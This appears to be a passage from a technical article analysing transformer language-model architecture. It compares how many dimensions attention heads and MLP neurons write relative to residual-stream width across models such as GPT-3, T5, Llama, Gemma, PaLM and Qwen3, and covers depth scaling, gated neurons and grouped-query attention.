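In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) trained 30 models with 17 million to 7 billion parameters and found a much larger penalty for depth. Near the top of this range, a 64-layer model had a loss 0.12 higher than a 32-layer one, whereas the gap between 32 and 179 layers in Dey and colleagues' experiment was only 0.044. The 64-layer model had 7% fewer parameters (6.38 billion against 6.86 billion), but by Kaplan and colleagues' exponent this would account for only a small part of the difference. Depth may raise the loss more at 7 billion parameters than at 1.5 billion, or the training settings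 may have suited the 64-layer model less well.

Fahim and Karim estimate that the best depth grows as the 0.12th power of training compute and the best width as its 0.34th power. Since the number of parameters grows as depth times width squared, it grows as the 0.80th power of compute. Depth, and with it $R$, would then grow only as the 0.15th power of the number of parameters.

A constant shape does have some support. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) notes that developers commonly scale width and depth in proportion, although existing theory couldn't justify the practice. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, offer a reason. They fitted about 200 results from the Chinchilla study with a formula in which limited width and limited depth each add to the loss separately. Both terms fell roughly in inverse proportion,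 to width in one case and to depth in the other:

$$\text{loss} \approx \frac{A}{d_{\text{model}}} + \frac{B}{L} + \text{terms that don't depend on the shape}$$

With $L d_{\text{model}}^2$ held fixed, this sum is lowest when $d_{\text{model}} / L = A / 2B$. Because that ratio is constant, the best shape is the same at every size, and the cube-root rule follows. The fit isn't precise enough to prove this. It gave an exponent of 0.98 ± 0.08 for width and 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth. If the central values are correct, $R$ grows as the 0.29th power of the number of parameters.

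The next table compares what each estimate would imply for a thousandfold larger model.

| Basis | $R$ grows as | Increase in $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| Constant shape | $P^{0.33}$ | 10-fold |
| Fit by Liu and colleagues | $P^{0.29}$ | 7.4-fold |
| GPT-3 family, smallest to largest | $P^{0.27}$ | 6.6-fold |
| Best shapes found by Dey and colleagues | $P^{0.20}$ | 4.1-fold |
| Optimum estimated by Fahim and Karim | $P^{0.15}$ | 2.8-fold |

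A model a thousand times larger than GPT-3 would have an $R$ of about 4,800 in the first case and about 1,350 in the last. These extrapolations go far beyond the data, and the figure for Dey and colleagues rests on only three sizes. The theory by Levine and colleagues predicts even slower growth, with the best depth rising only as the logarithm of the width. $R$ rises with model size in all the estimates, and in none of their central values does it rise faster than the cube root of model size.

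### How much the deep layers contribute

$R$ gives every layer equal weight, but in trained models the later layers tend to change the stream less, partly because the stream is a running sum. If every block adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others, the sum has length 2 after four additions and length 10 after a hundred, so each new write changes the stream's direction less. Since each block reads a normalised copy of the stream, the size of its write doesn't automatically grow with the stream.

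GPT-2's initialization already partly accounted for this build-up. Radford and colleagues divided the initial weights of the residual layers by the square root of the number of those layers. If attention and MLP blocks count separately, GPT-2 XL has 96 of them, and each began training with weights about a tenth of their usual size.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) divided the length of each layer's contribution by the length of the stream at that point in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. The result was fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers.

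They then removed one layer at a time and recorded how much the later layers' contributions changed. The change was large when the removed layer was in the first half of the model and small when it was in the second. Removing a second-half layer also had almost no effect on the processing of later tokens, but it affected the prediction for the current token about as much as removing a first-half layer did. The second half of the model seems mainly to adjust the current prediction, and its layers depend little on one another. The main measurements used only ten mathematics problems, but other Llama and Qwen models gave similar results.

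This matters for the ratio because the case for a bottleneck rests on layers sending information to one another. The upper 40 of the 80 layers contribute half of $R$ but do little of the communicating in this model. A count of the dimensions that later layers depend on would be lower than $R$, perhaps much lower, but nobody seems to have made one.

Additional layers may also do much the same work as the existing ones. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the stream of a deep Qwen model from that of a shallower one, and each layer best matched the layer at the same relative depth. The deeper model appeared to spread a similar computation over more steps. Liu and colleagues found that in Pythia, a family of research models of different sizes, each middle layer turned the stream by an angle roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. A model with twice the depth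 has twice the $R$, but each of its middle layers turns the stream about half as far.

Liu and colleagues think that most layers act like separate estimates of the same quantity, so that averaging them cancels part of their errors. Kaplan and colleagues had suggested in 2020 that something like this could explain why a model's shape mattered so little. Successive layers' changes to the stream are only weakly related and the loss falls as $1/L$, both of which fit this explanation. It doesn't describe the whole model, since the first and last layers behave differently and groups of layers can still have separate functions.

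Kamigaito, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity of Transformer Layers*, show mathematically when such averaging helps. They treat each layer's contribution to the output scores as a prediction of its own. The squared error of the average prediction is then

$$\text{error of the average} = \text{average error of the layers} - \text{diversity}$$

where diversity is the average squared distance of the layers' predictions from their mean. If a new layer repeats what the others already write, it adds 5 to $R$ and nothing to diversity. Under the simplifying assumption that the layers' outputs are independent once the correct answer is known, each new layer also helps less than the one before. The argument works for individual neurons too, so it applies to the same units that the ratio counts.

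Researchers call the weak contribution of late layers the "curse of depth", after a 2025 paper by Sun and colleagues. According to *DepthBench* (2026), that paper traces the problem to the growth of the running sum. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) tested the idea by varying only the number of layers, from 12 to 32. The deeper models made less use of their layers, and their last layers were easier to interchange.

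To slow the growth of the sum, Sun and colleagues divide the normalised input to each block by the square root of the layer's position. But *SpanNorm* (2026) reports that this made a model with 5 billion parameters worse than the ordinary design, and *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports that it shifted useful computation towards earlier layers, the opposite of its purpose. Models that began training with few layers and gained more during training did make better use of their later layers, but their $R$ was no lower than that of ordinary models with the same final depth.

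Although late layers contribute weakly, deeper models generally performed better among the 132 published models that Csordás and colleagues compared, even after they controlled for other measures of size. But *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that, when all models used the same learning rate, the standard transformer design stopped improving beyond 256 layers and got worse at 512. With 5 writing dimensions per layer for each dimension of the stream, those depths would give ratios of 1,280 and 2,560, well above that of any GPT-2, GPT-3, Gopher or Chinchilla model.

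## How the width of the MLP layers changes the ratio

A model's total ratio is its per-layer ratio multiplied by its number of layers. In the GPT-2, GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models, the per-layer ratio stayed close to 5 because every layer had four MLP neurons for each dimension of the stream. Among models from other developers, Meta's Llama 1 has about 2.7 neurons per stream dimension, Google's Gemma 7B has 8, and the largest T5 model, also from Google, has 64.

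### The factor of four

Vaswani and colleagues gave no reason for pairing 2,048 neurons with a stream of 512 dimensions. They also tried half and twice as many neurons, testing each model on English-to-German translation with BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations. The score rose from 25.4 with 1,024 neurons ($m = 2$) to 25.8 with the standard 2,048 ($m = 4$) and 26.2 with 4,096 ($m = 8$). But the number of parameters also rose, from 53 million to 65 million and 90 million, so the test mostly shows that bigger models translate better, and doesn't show that four is the best use of a fixed number of parameters. By 2020, Kaplan and colleagues were calling the factor of four standard.

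Neurons usually make up most of $r$ because they add writing dimensions with few weights. An ordinary neuron needs two sets of d_model weights, one to read and one to write. Each dimension of a head's result vector needs four if the head has its own keys and values, three to read for the query, key and value and one to write. With $a = 1$ and $m = 4$, the MLP block has two thirds of the layer's weights but four fifths of its writing dimensions.

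*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) also puts the MLP share of a model's parameters at about two thirds, and the usual range of $m$ at 2 to 4. It mentions one argument for making the MLP share so large: MLP blocks act as a memory and help the model recall facts. On that view, adding neurons gives the model more room for knowledge, and the higher ratio is a side effect.

### T5-11B, with 80 writing dimensions per layer for each stream dimension

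T5 is an encoder-decoder model. A stack of encoder layers processes the input text, and a separate stack of decoder layers produces the output. The input and output tokens have separate residual streams, so each stack has its own ratio.

The T5 paper, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), describes five model sizes. The three largest all have a d_model of 1,024 and 24 layers in each stack, and differ only in their attention heads and the width of their MLP layers.

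| Model | Heads × width | $a$ | Neurons per layer | $m$ | Encoder $r$ | Encoder $R$ | Decoder $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 Large | 16 × 64 | 1 | 4,096 | 4 | 5 | 120 | 144 |
| T5-3B | 32 × 128 | 4 | 16,384 | 16 | 20 | 480 | 576 |
| T5-11B | 128 × 128 | 16 | 65,536 | 64 | 80 | 1,920 | 2,304 |

The decoder figures are higher because each decoder layer has a second attention block, cross-attention. Its heads compute their keys and values from the encoder's output but write to the decoder's stream, so they count toward the decoder's ratio. One decoder layer of T5-11B writes $16 + 16 + 64 = 96$ dimensions for each dimension of its stream.

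The encoder of T5-11B has four times the $R$ of the largest GPT-3, although the whole T5 model has a sixteenth as many parameters. From T5 Large to T5-11B, the number of weights in each encoder layer grew 16-fold while the stream stayed the same width, so $R$ also grew 16-fold. If the shape had stayed constant, the cube-root rule would have given only a 2.5-fold increase, to about 300.

T5-11B's designers widened its MLP blocks because chips such as Google's TPUs are most efficient at large dense matrix multiplications, which is what a wide MLP block consists of. The model did best of the five T5 sizes on every task and set new records on 18 of 24. A ratio near 2,000 evidently didn't stop a larger model from improving on a smaller one. But nobody can tell from these results whether the narrow stream held the model back, because there is no 11-billion-parameter T5 with a wider stream to compare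 it with.

### Gated neurons and the 8/3 rule

Most newer models use gated neurons, which change the number of parameters needed for each writing dimension. Shazeer (2020) tested several gated designs, including SwiGLU, in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. A SwiGLU neuron takes two readings of the stream, a gate value from the gate matrix and an up value from the up matrix. It applies the Swish function to the gate value and multiplies the result by the up value to get its activation. The down matrix holds the write directions.

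Suppose a neuron's up value is −3. If its gate value is 2, Swish turns the gate value into about 1.76 and the activation is about −5.3. If the gate value is −4, Swish turns it into about −0.07 and the activation is only about 0.2. The gate value thus controls how much of the up value gets through.

A gated block has three matrices where an ordinary one has two, so with the same number of neurons it would have 50% more weights. To compare the designs fairly, Shazeer reduced the number of neurons by a third. For an ordinary block with $m = 4$, the matching gated block satisfies

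$$3 \times m \times d_{\text{model}}^2 = 2 \times 4 \times d_{\text{model}}^2, \qquad m = \frac{8}{3} \approx 2.67$$

With $a = 1$, the per-layer ratio falls from 5 to 3.67. The layer has fewer write directions and more read directions, but it still has $12\,d_{\text{model}}^2$ weights, so $R$ is 27% lower at the same depth, width and parameter count.

Shazeer's test used a T5 model with 12 layers in each stack and a d_model of 768. The ordinary version had 3,072 neurons per layer and the gated versions had 2,048, which lowered the encoder's $R$ from 60 to 44. After full training on filling in missing stretches of text, the loss was 1.677 with ReLU neurons and 1.636 with SwiGLU neurons. Repeated shorter runs of the same design differed by about 0.01 or less, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. SwiGLU also raised the average score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, from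 72.8 to 74.6.

The models with the lower ratio performed better, but the ratio may not have contributed, because gating also changes what each neuron can compute. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood.

### Llama 1

Touvron and colleagues used SwiGLU and the 8/3 rule for all four sizes of Llama 1. They state the rule but not the exact neuron counts, which come from rounding up to the next multiple of 256, as in the 7B model.

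| Model | Layers | d_model | Neurons per layer | $m$ | $r$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 32 | 4,096 | 11,008 | 2.69 | 3.69 | 118 |
| Llama 1 13B | 40 | 5,120 | 13,824 | 2.70 | 3.70 | 148 |
| Llama 1 33B | 60 | 6,656 | 17,920 | 2.69 | 3.69 | 222 |
| Llama 1 65B | 80 | 8,192 | 22,016 | 2.69 | 3.69 | 295 |

The largest Llama model and Chinchilla both have 80 layers and a d_model of 8,192, but Llama's $R$ is 295 and Chinchilla's is 400. The heads contribute 80 to each total, so the difference comes entirely from the neurons, of which Llama has 22,016 per layer and Chinchilla has 32,768. Yet the MLP blocks of the two models have almost the same number of weights.

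Part of the difference between model families therefore depends on what one counts. Counting both input branches of a gated neuron as separate units would give Llama 1 65B an $R$ of 510 and make it look more oversubscribed than Chinchilla. That count would be wrong for writes, but it illustrates that a gap of about 25% between a gated and an ungated model is weak evidence of how much each has to communicate.

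*The Case for Co-Designing Model Architectures with Hardware* (2024) calls the 8/3 rule only a suggestion and warns that the exact fraction tends to produce matrix sizes that run slowly on GPUs. In its search of nearby sizes, 11,008 was one of the fastest. *Deep Kernel Fusion for Transformers* (2026) gives 3.5 to 4 neurons per stream dimension as the usual range for SwiGLU models, well above 8/3. A gated layer with $m = 4$ and $a = 1$ has an $r$ of 5, like a GPT-2 layer, but it has $16\,d_{\text{model}}^2$ weights instead of $12\,d_{\text{model}}^2$.

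### Gemma 7B and its doubled feed-forward width

Gemma 7B has a d_model of 3,072, 28 layers, and 16 heads of width 256. The heads write 4,096 dimensions per layer, so $a$ is 1.33. The MLP has 24,576 neurons per layer, so $m$ is 8. The configuration table in *Gemma* (2024) lists 49,152 "feedforward hidden dims", twice the number of neurons, because that figure includes both input branches of GeGLU, a gated design like SwiGLU.

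The published parameter count settles the matter. With 24,576 neurons, the weights in one layer are

$$4 \times 3{,}072 \times 4{,}096 + 3 \times 3{,}072 \times 24{,}576 \approx 276.8 \text{ million}$$

Over 28 layers, including the small normalisation terms, this comes to 7,751,248,896 parameters, exactly the non-embedding count that the Gemma team reports. With 49,152 neurons per layer, the total would be about 14.1 billion.

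The correct $m$ is therefore 8, and

$$R = 28 \times (1.33 + 8) \approx 261$$

Using the width as listed in the table would give an $R$ of 485. The same check shows that Gemma 2B has 16,384 neurons per MLP layer, half its listed width of 32,768. Its $m$ is therefore also 8, and with an $a$ of 1 and 18 layers, its $R$ is 162.

Published tables use similar names for two different ways of counting MLP width. Each gated neuron is counted once in Llama's feed-forward width and twice in Gemma's, so copying the two figures into one table makes Gemma's MLP blocks look twice as wide as they are. The safest way to check the width is to look at the shape of the output matrix, which has one row or column per neuron. If the weights aren't available, the parameter count also works.

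Even when the dimensions are counted correctly, Gemma 7B has more than twice the $R$ of Llama 1 7B, with four fewer layers. This is because Gemma has a narrower residual stream and has 82% of each layer's weights in the MLP block.

### Varying the MLP width at a fixed model size

To find out whether a high $m$ helps or hurts, researchers need to compare models of the same size. Kaplan and colleagues did this in 2020 by changing the number of neurons and adjusting d_model to keep the total parameter count constant. The loss varied by only a few percent over a wide range of shapes.

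This design changes $m$ and the width of the stream together. If a developer raises $m$ from 4 to 16 with $a$ fixed at 1, the stream must be 42% narrower to keep the same number of weights. $R$ then rises 3.4-fold, partly because $m$ is larger and partly because the stream has fewer dimensions. The result therefore shows only that loss isn't very sensitive to the two changes combined.

In *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture*, Bian, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger set of experiments, training more than 200 models in the style of Llama 3.2, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters outside the embeddings. At each size they kept the number of layers fixed and varied both the width of the stream and the division of parameters between MLP and attention. The loss was lowest at an intermediate ratio of MLP parameters to attention parameters and rose on either side of it.

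They used the smaller models to fit a formula for the best shape. The predicted shape has about as many parameters in attention as in the MLP blocks. An ordinary GPT-2 layer has twice as many in the MLP block as in attention, and the Llama 3.2 1B design has 4.8 times as many. They then trained models with the predicted shape, called Panda, on 100 billion tokens and compared them with the Llama 3.2 shapes trained on the same data. They also looked for the fastest shape that would match Llama's loss, and trained a model called Surefire-1B with it. The accuracy figures are averages over nine tasks. The head counts of Surefire-1B and the 3B models follow from their published parameter counts and ratios.

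| Model | d_model | Heads × width | Neurons per layer | $a$ | $m$ | $R$ | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B shape | 2,048 | 32 × 64 | 8,192 | 1 | 4 | 80 | 2.803 | 54.9% |
| Panda-1B | 2,560 | 72 × 64 | 4,096 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 54.4 | 2.782 | 57.0% |
| Surefire-1B | 2,560 | 36 × 64 | 6,144 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 52.8 | 2.804 | 55.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B shape | 3,072 | 24 × 128 | 8,192 | 1 | 2.67 | 102.7 | 2.625 | 61.9% |
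| Panda-3B | 4,096 | 36 × 128 | 4,096 | 1.13 | 1 | 59.5 | 2.619 | 62.5% |

At both sizes, the Panda model has a lower $R$ and a slightly lower loss than the Llama shape. The other rows and the smaller models don't support the general conclusion that less oversubscription is better. Surefire-1B has the lowest $R$ of the three 1B models but the same loss as the Llama shape, whose $R$ is 80.

The smaller models separate the two changes. In one series with 297 million parameters, d_model stayed at 1,536 while the number of heads rose from 8 to 80 and the number of neurons fell from 4,864 to 1,024. $R$ rose only from 42 to 48 because these models share each set of keys and values among four heads. Each dimension that a head writes therefore needs only 2.5 sets of d_model weights, close to the 3 that a gated neuron needs. The loss still followed a U-shaped curve across this series, so the balance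 between attention and MLP matters for reasons that $R$ doesn't capture.

Widening the stream has a much larger effect on $R$. At a fixed parameter count, a wider stream means fewer heads and neurons, and each is a smaller fraction of the width, so $R$ is roughly inversely proportional to the square of d_model. The 80-million-parameter models ranged from a d_model of 384, with an $R$ of about 200, to 2,048, with an $R$ of about 7. The loss was again worse at both ends. Bian and colleagues' formula gives a best width of roughly 715 for this size, and their models with a d_model of 768 had ratios of around 50. A very low ratio therefore didn't help, at least when it came from having too few heads and neurons.

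Speed is one reason developers keep making MLP blocks so wide, even if a smaller MLP gives a better model. When a model generates text, each attention head has to compare the current token with all the earlier ones, which takes time that the parameter count doesn't reflect. In one test on an Nvidia H200, Panda-1B generated about 6,200 tokens per second, compared with 9,300 for the Llama shape and 11,300 for Surefire-1B. A developer who serves millions of users might well accept a loss 0.02 higher for that extra speed.

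The best ratio of MLP to attention parameters may also change with model size. Using all their smaller models, Bian and colleagues estimated that the best ratio for a 3B model is 1.06. Using only the 1B models, they estimated 1.23, and a model with that ratio reached a lower loss, 2.606 against 2.619. For mixture-of-experts models, *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) finds that the best division of computation between experts and attention changes with total computation. Nobody has shown that a ratio near 1 would suit a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

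### What additional neurons contribute

Adding neurons alone raises $R$ in direct proportion, but the useful activity in the MLP block seems to grow more slowly. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) estimated in two ways how many directions this activity occupies, using Llama-style models with 70, 130 and 250 million parameters. The estimate that includes weak directions grew almost in proportion to the number of neurons, with exponents of 0.87 to 1.07. The estimate that mainly reflects the strongest directions had exponents of only 0.41 to 0.60, so doubling the neurons would increase the number of strong directions by a third to a half. These last exponents are rough because the second estimate was noisy, especially in the smallest and largest models.

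*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) found a sharper limit in one-layer models that had to memorise random sequences. The heads together wrote as many dimensions as the stream had, and the number of neurons varied. Performance was much worse with fewer neurons than stream dimensions, and adding neurons beyond $m \approx 1$, where $r \approx 2$, improved it only marginally. A one-layer model has no later layers to communicate with, so this result is better evidence of how many neurons memorisation needs than of crowding in the stream.

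At the other extreme, *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) removed the MLP blocks, which makes $m$ zero. The models had 6 to 87 million parameters and trained on up to 105 billion tokens. At the same depth, the standard transformer's loss was 0.47 nats (the usual unit of loss) lower, a far larger gap than any in the Panda comparisons. Much of this gap comes from deleting two thirds of the parameters outside the embeddings. When the two designs used the same training compute instead, the gap was 0.26 nats.

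The attention-only models were better at answering from a text they were given and worse at answering from what they had learned in training. This fits the idea that MLP blocks store knowledge. It also means that $m$ affects what a model is good at, which may not show up in an average loss.

A developer can also move neurons between layers without changing the total. Nearly all models give every layer the same number of neurons, and *Geometry-Guided Layerwise FFN Width Allocation in Transformers* (2026) describes this as a convention with no clear evidence that it is best. As evidence that placement matters, it cites a 440-million-parameter model whose designers moved neurons from later layers to earlier ones within the same parameter and computation budget.

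Moving neurons in this way leaves $R$ unchanged but changes how much the layers have written to the stream by a given depth. For example, if a 12-layer model with $a = 1$ has an $m$ of 6 in its first six layers and 2 in its last six, $R$ is still 60, as in GPT-2 small. But by the midpoint the layers have written 42 dimensions for each dimension of the stream instead of 30, and 25% fewer pairs of neurons can communicate across the midpoint.

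## How head count and grouped-query attention change the ratio

Attention heads contribute $a$, the other part of the per-layer ratio. When a layer's head widths add up to d_model, $a$ is 1 regardless of the number of heads.

The head ratio changes only if a developer sets the number and width of the heads independently. In many newer models, several heads share keys and values. Sharing doesn't change $a$ by itself, but it frees parameters that developers often use for more neurons or heads.

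### Models whose heads don't match the stream

Google's PaLM 540B has 118 layers, each with 48 heads of width 256, as Pope, Douglas and colleagues (2022) report in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*. The heads write 12,288 dimensions into a stream of 18,432, so $a$ is two thirds. With four neurons per stream dimension,

$$R = 118 \times \left(\frac{12{,}288}{18{,}432} + 4\right) \approx 551$$

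If the heads had matched the stream, $R$ would have been 590.

PaLM also runs the attention and MLP blocks of each layer in parallel. Both read the same normalised state, and the model adds both outputs to the stream. This doesn't affect $R$, but an MLP block can't use what the attention block in its own layer writes. Pope and colleagues found that running the blocks one after the other made generation 14% slower per step.

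Pope and colleagues padded the 48 heads to 64 so that the heads would divide evenly among 64 or more chips. The padding added 18 billion parameters, which is consistent with a stream width of 18,432. Each dimension of a head's result vector needs d_model weights for the query and d_model weights for the output, so the 16 added heads should add $16 \times 256 \times 2 \times 118 \times 18{,}432 \approx 17.8$ billion. Counting all 64 heads would give an $a$ of 0.89 and an $R$ of 577, although the 16 added heads presumably write nothing to the stream.

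In Alibaba's Qwen3 models, by contrast, the combined width of the heads exceeds d_model. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) lists Qwen3-32B with 64 layers, a d_model of 5,120 and 64 heads of width 128. The heads write 8,192 dimensions per layer, so $a$ is 1.6. With an $m$ of 5, the per-layer ratio is 6.6 and $R$ is about 422.

All six dense Qwen3 models (those without mixture-of-experts layers) use heads of width 128, whatever the width of the stream. The smallest has a d_model of 1,024, which the original design would split into eight heads of that width. It has 16, so its $a$ is 2.

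| Model | Layers | d_model | Heads × width | $a$ | $m$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 1,024 | 16 × 128 | 2 | 3 | 140 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 2,048 | 16 × 128 | 1 | 3 | 112 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 2,560 | 32 × 128 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 194 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 4,096 | 32 × 128 | 1 | 3 | 144 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 5,120 | 40 × 128 | 1 | 3.4 | 176 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 5,120 | 64 × 128 | 1.6 | 5 | 422 |
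| Mistral-Small-24B | 40 | 5,120 | 32 × 128 | 0.8 | 6.4 | 288 |
| PaLM 540B | 118 | 18,432 | 48 × 256 | 0.67 | 4 | 551 |

The values of $m$ for the Qwen3 and Mistral models give the same total parameter counts as *Positions Are Not Facts*, for example 32.76 billion for Qwen3-32B.

Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B have streams of the same width, but the larger model has 2.4 times the $R$ because it has 1.6 times as many layers and each layer writes 1.5 times as many dimensions. PaLM has about 16 times as many parameters as Qwen3-32B, but its $R$ is only 30% higher because its stream is much wider.

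*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, three of which use the depth, stream width and head configuration of Qwen3-4B, 8B and 32B. Only the 8B version keeps Qwen3's MLP width, so its $R$ is still 144. The 4B version has an $m$ of 4 and an $R$ of 202. The 32B version has 26,624 neurons per layer, which gives it an $m$ of 5.2 and an $R$ of 435.

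Dividing d_model by the number of heads is a common way to get the head width, but it always makes $a$ equal to 1. *Reviser* (2026) calculates the width this way for Qwen2.5-32B and correctly gets 128. For Qwen3-32B, the same division gives 80 instead of 128, which would put $R$ at 384 instead of 422. Reading the head width from the configuration file or the shape of the output matrix is safer.

### How heads share keys and values

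When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The chip has to load this store, called the KV cache, from memory for every new token. For a model of more than 500 billion parameters with ordinary attention, Pope and colleagues estimate that the cache takes up 3 terabytes for 512 texts of 2,048 tokens each, which is three times the size of the model.

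*Fast Transformer Decoding* (Shazeer, 2019) proposed multi-query attention, in which all heads of a layer share one set of keys and values. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) generalised this to grouped-query attention, which divides the heads into groups and gives each group its own keys and values. This is equivalent to multi-query attention when there is one group and to ordinary multi-head attention when there are as many groups as heads.

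A layer with 64 heads in eight groups works as follows:

1. For each token, the layer computes eight keys and eight values from the stream, one of each per group, and stores them in the cache. Multi-head attention would compute and store 64 of each.
2. For the current token, it also computes 64 queries, one per head.
3. Each head compares its own query with its group's keys to get its own attention pattern, mixes the group's values in those proportions, and writes the result to the stream through its own output matrix.

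In Shazeer's code for multi-query attention, all heads share the matrices that produce keys and values, but each head still has its own block of the query and output matrices.

Multi-query and grouped-query attention are much faster than multi-head attention. In Shazeer's translation model, the decoder took 46 microseconds per token with multi-head attention and 3.8 with multi-query attention. Ainslie and colleagues found that a version of T5 took 1.51 seconds per sample with multi-head attention, 0.28 with eight groups and 0.24 with a single group.

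### Dimensions written and value dimensions available

When query heads share key-value heads, an attention layer still has n_query_heads × d_head writing dimensions. But each token that the heads attend to has only n_kv_heads × d_head value dimensions.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives Llama 3 70B 64 query heads, 8 key-value heads and a d_model of 8,192. Each head has width 128, so the heads write $64 \times 128 = 8{,}192$ dimensions per layer, and $a$ is 1. Because eight query heads share each key-value head, each token has $8 \times 128 = 1{,}024$ value dimensions per layer, and one layer can copy at most an eighth of the stream's dimensions from one token to another. With multi-head attention, each token would have 8,192 value dimensions, and one layer could in principle copy the whole stream.

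The heads in a group can together write more dimensions than one token's value vector has, because each head can mix the value vectors of several tokens differently. Suppose two heads share value vectors of width 2, with (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". If the first head weights the two tokens 0.9 and 0.1 and the second weights them 0.2 and 0.8, their result vectors are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8). Each head's output matrix then writes its result in its own set of directions. If both heads attend only to "cat", both result vectors are (1, 0).

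In the second case, the separate output matrices act together as one. For a group whose heads all give their full attention to token $j$, the group's total contribution is

$$\sum_{h} W_O^{h}\, v_j = \Big(\sum_{h} W_O^{h}\Big) v_j$$

The sum of the output matrices is a matrix with d_head columns, so the group can write in at most d_head directions. In Llama 3 70B, that would be 128 directions for each group of eight heads and 1,024 for the layer.

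At the first token of a text, each head can attend only to that token, so the result vectors within each group coincide in every layer. More generally, if the heads of a group spread their attention over $k$ tokens with given weights, the group can write at most $k \times d_{\text{head}}$ independent dimensions, up to the total for all its heads. A group of eight heads therefore needs at least eight tokens and eight linearly independent attention patterns to use all its writing dimensions at once.

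Each query head in a group counts separately because the heads can usually attend to different tokens and their output matrices can write in separate directions. Counting only the value dimensions would lower $a$ for Llama 3 70B to 0.125 and $R$ from 360 to 290, which would understate what the layer can write across all texts. How many dimensions the layer uses on a particular text depends on how much the attention patterns within a group differ, which a configuration file doesn't show.

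A model can also combine layers of both types. *ArchSpace* (2026) describes models based on the Qwen3.5 design, in which three Gated DeltaNet layers precede each ordinary attention layer. Gated DeltaNet replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size memory. In the largest of these models, an ordinary attention layer has 16 query heads of width 256 but two key-value heads. A DeltaNet layer has 32 value heads of width 128, which share 16 sets of keys. Both layers write 4,096 dimensions, but a token has 512 value dimensions in an ordinary attention layer and 4,096 in a DeltaNet layer.

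### What fewer value dimensions cost

Ainslie and colleagues come close to testing the value side alone. In a trained T5 model with multi-head attention, they replaced the key matrices in each group of heads with their average, did the same for the value matrices, and then continued training for 5% of the original number of steps. The query matrices, output matrices and neurons kept their sizes, so $R$ did not change.

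The original model averaged 47.2 across seven tests of summarisation, translation and question answering, compared with 47.1 for the version with eight groups and 46.6 for the version with one group. The much smaller T5 Large, with multi-head attention, averaged 46.0. Scores therefore fell little when each token had far fewer value dimensions, although the converted versions had also trained slightly longer than the original. The conversion changed only the decoder, since the encoder processes all input tokens in parallel and gains less from a small cache.

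Shazeer tested making the cache equally small by cutting the heads instead. The language models in the next table all have six layers, a d_model of 1,024 and 192 million parameters. Shazeer kept the parameter count constant by widening the MLP blocks in the models with smaller attention blocks. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Attention | Heads × width | Value dimensions per token | $a$ | $m$ | $R$ | Perplexity |
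|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 8 × 128 | 1,024 | 1 | 8 | 54 | 29.9 |
| Multi-query | 8 × 128 | 128 | 1 | 8.875 | 59.25 | 30.2 |
| Multi-head, narrow heads | 8 × 16 | 128 | 0.125 | 9.75 | 59.25 | 30.9 |
| Multi-head, one head | 1 × 128 | 128 | 0.125 | 9.75 | 59.25 | 31.2 |

The last three models have the same number of parameters, the same cache size and exactly the same $R$. The ratios are equal because a neuron in these models uses 2 × d_model weights, as does each extra dimension of a head that shares its keys and values. Shazeer could therefore exchange one for the other without changing the parameter count or the ratio.

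Multi-query attention still did clearly better than the other two and avoided most of the loss from a smaller cache. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wider writes, because narrow heads also have narrower queries and keys, and a single head has only one attention pattern. But it does show that how the writing dimensions are divided between heads and neurons can matter even when $R$ is fixed.

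Multi-query attention can also make training unstable, which these averages don't show. Ainslie and colleagues trained several T5 Large models with it from scratch, and the loss spiked repeatedly. The models then failed completely when the team fine-tuned them on tasks with long inputs. Models converted to grouped-query attention appeared to be stable.

### Where the saved parameters go

Sharing keys and values removes weights that read from the stream. Let $g$ be the number of key-value heads divided by the number of query heads. The query and output matrices of a layer each have $a\,d_{\text{model}}^2$ weights, and the key and value matrices each have $a g\,d_{\text{model}}^2$. A gated MLP block has $3m\,d_{\text{model}}^2$, so the total is

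$$d_{\text{model}}^2 \left[\,a(2 + 2g) + 3m\,\right]$$

With $a = 1$, multi-head attention ($g = 1$) needs $4\,d_{\text{model}}^2$ weights and eight-way sharing ($g = 1/8$) needs $2.25\,d_{\text{model}}^2$, a saving of $1.75\,d_{\text{model}}^2$. If the developer uses all the saved weights for gated neurons, $m$ can rise by $1.75 / 3 \approx 0.58$. Starting from the 8/3 rule, $m$ rises from 2.67 to 3.25 and $r$ rises 16%, from 3.67 to 4.25, at the same model size.

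Sharing among more heads adds little, since even $g = 0$ would save only $2\,d_{\text{model}}^2$ and raise $m$ to 3.33.

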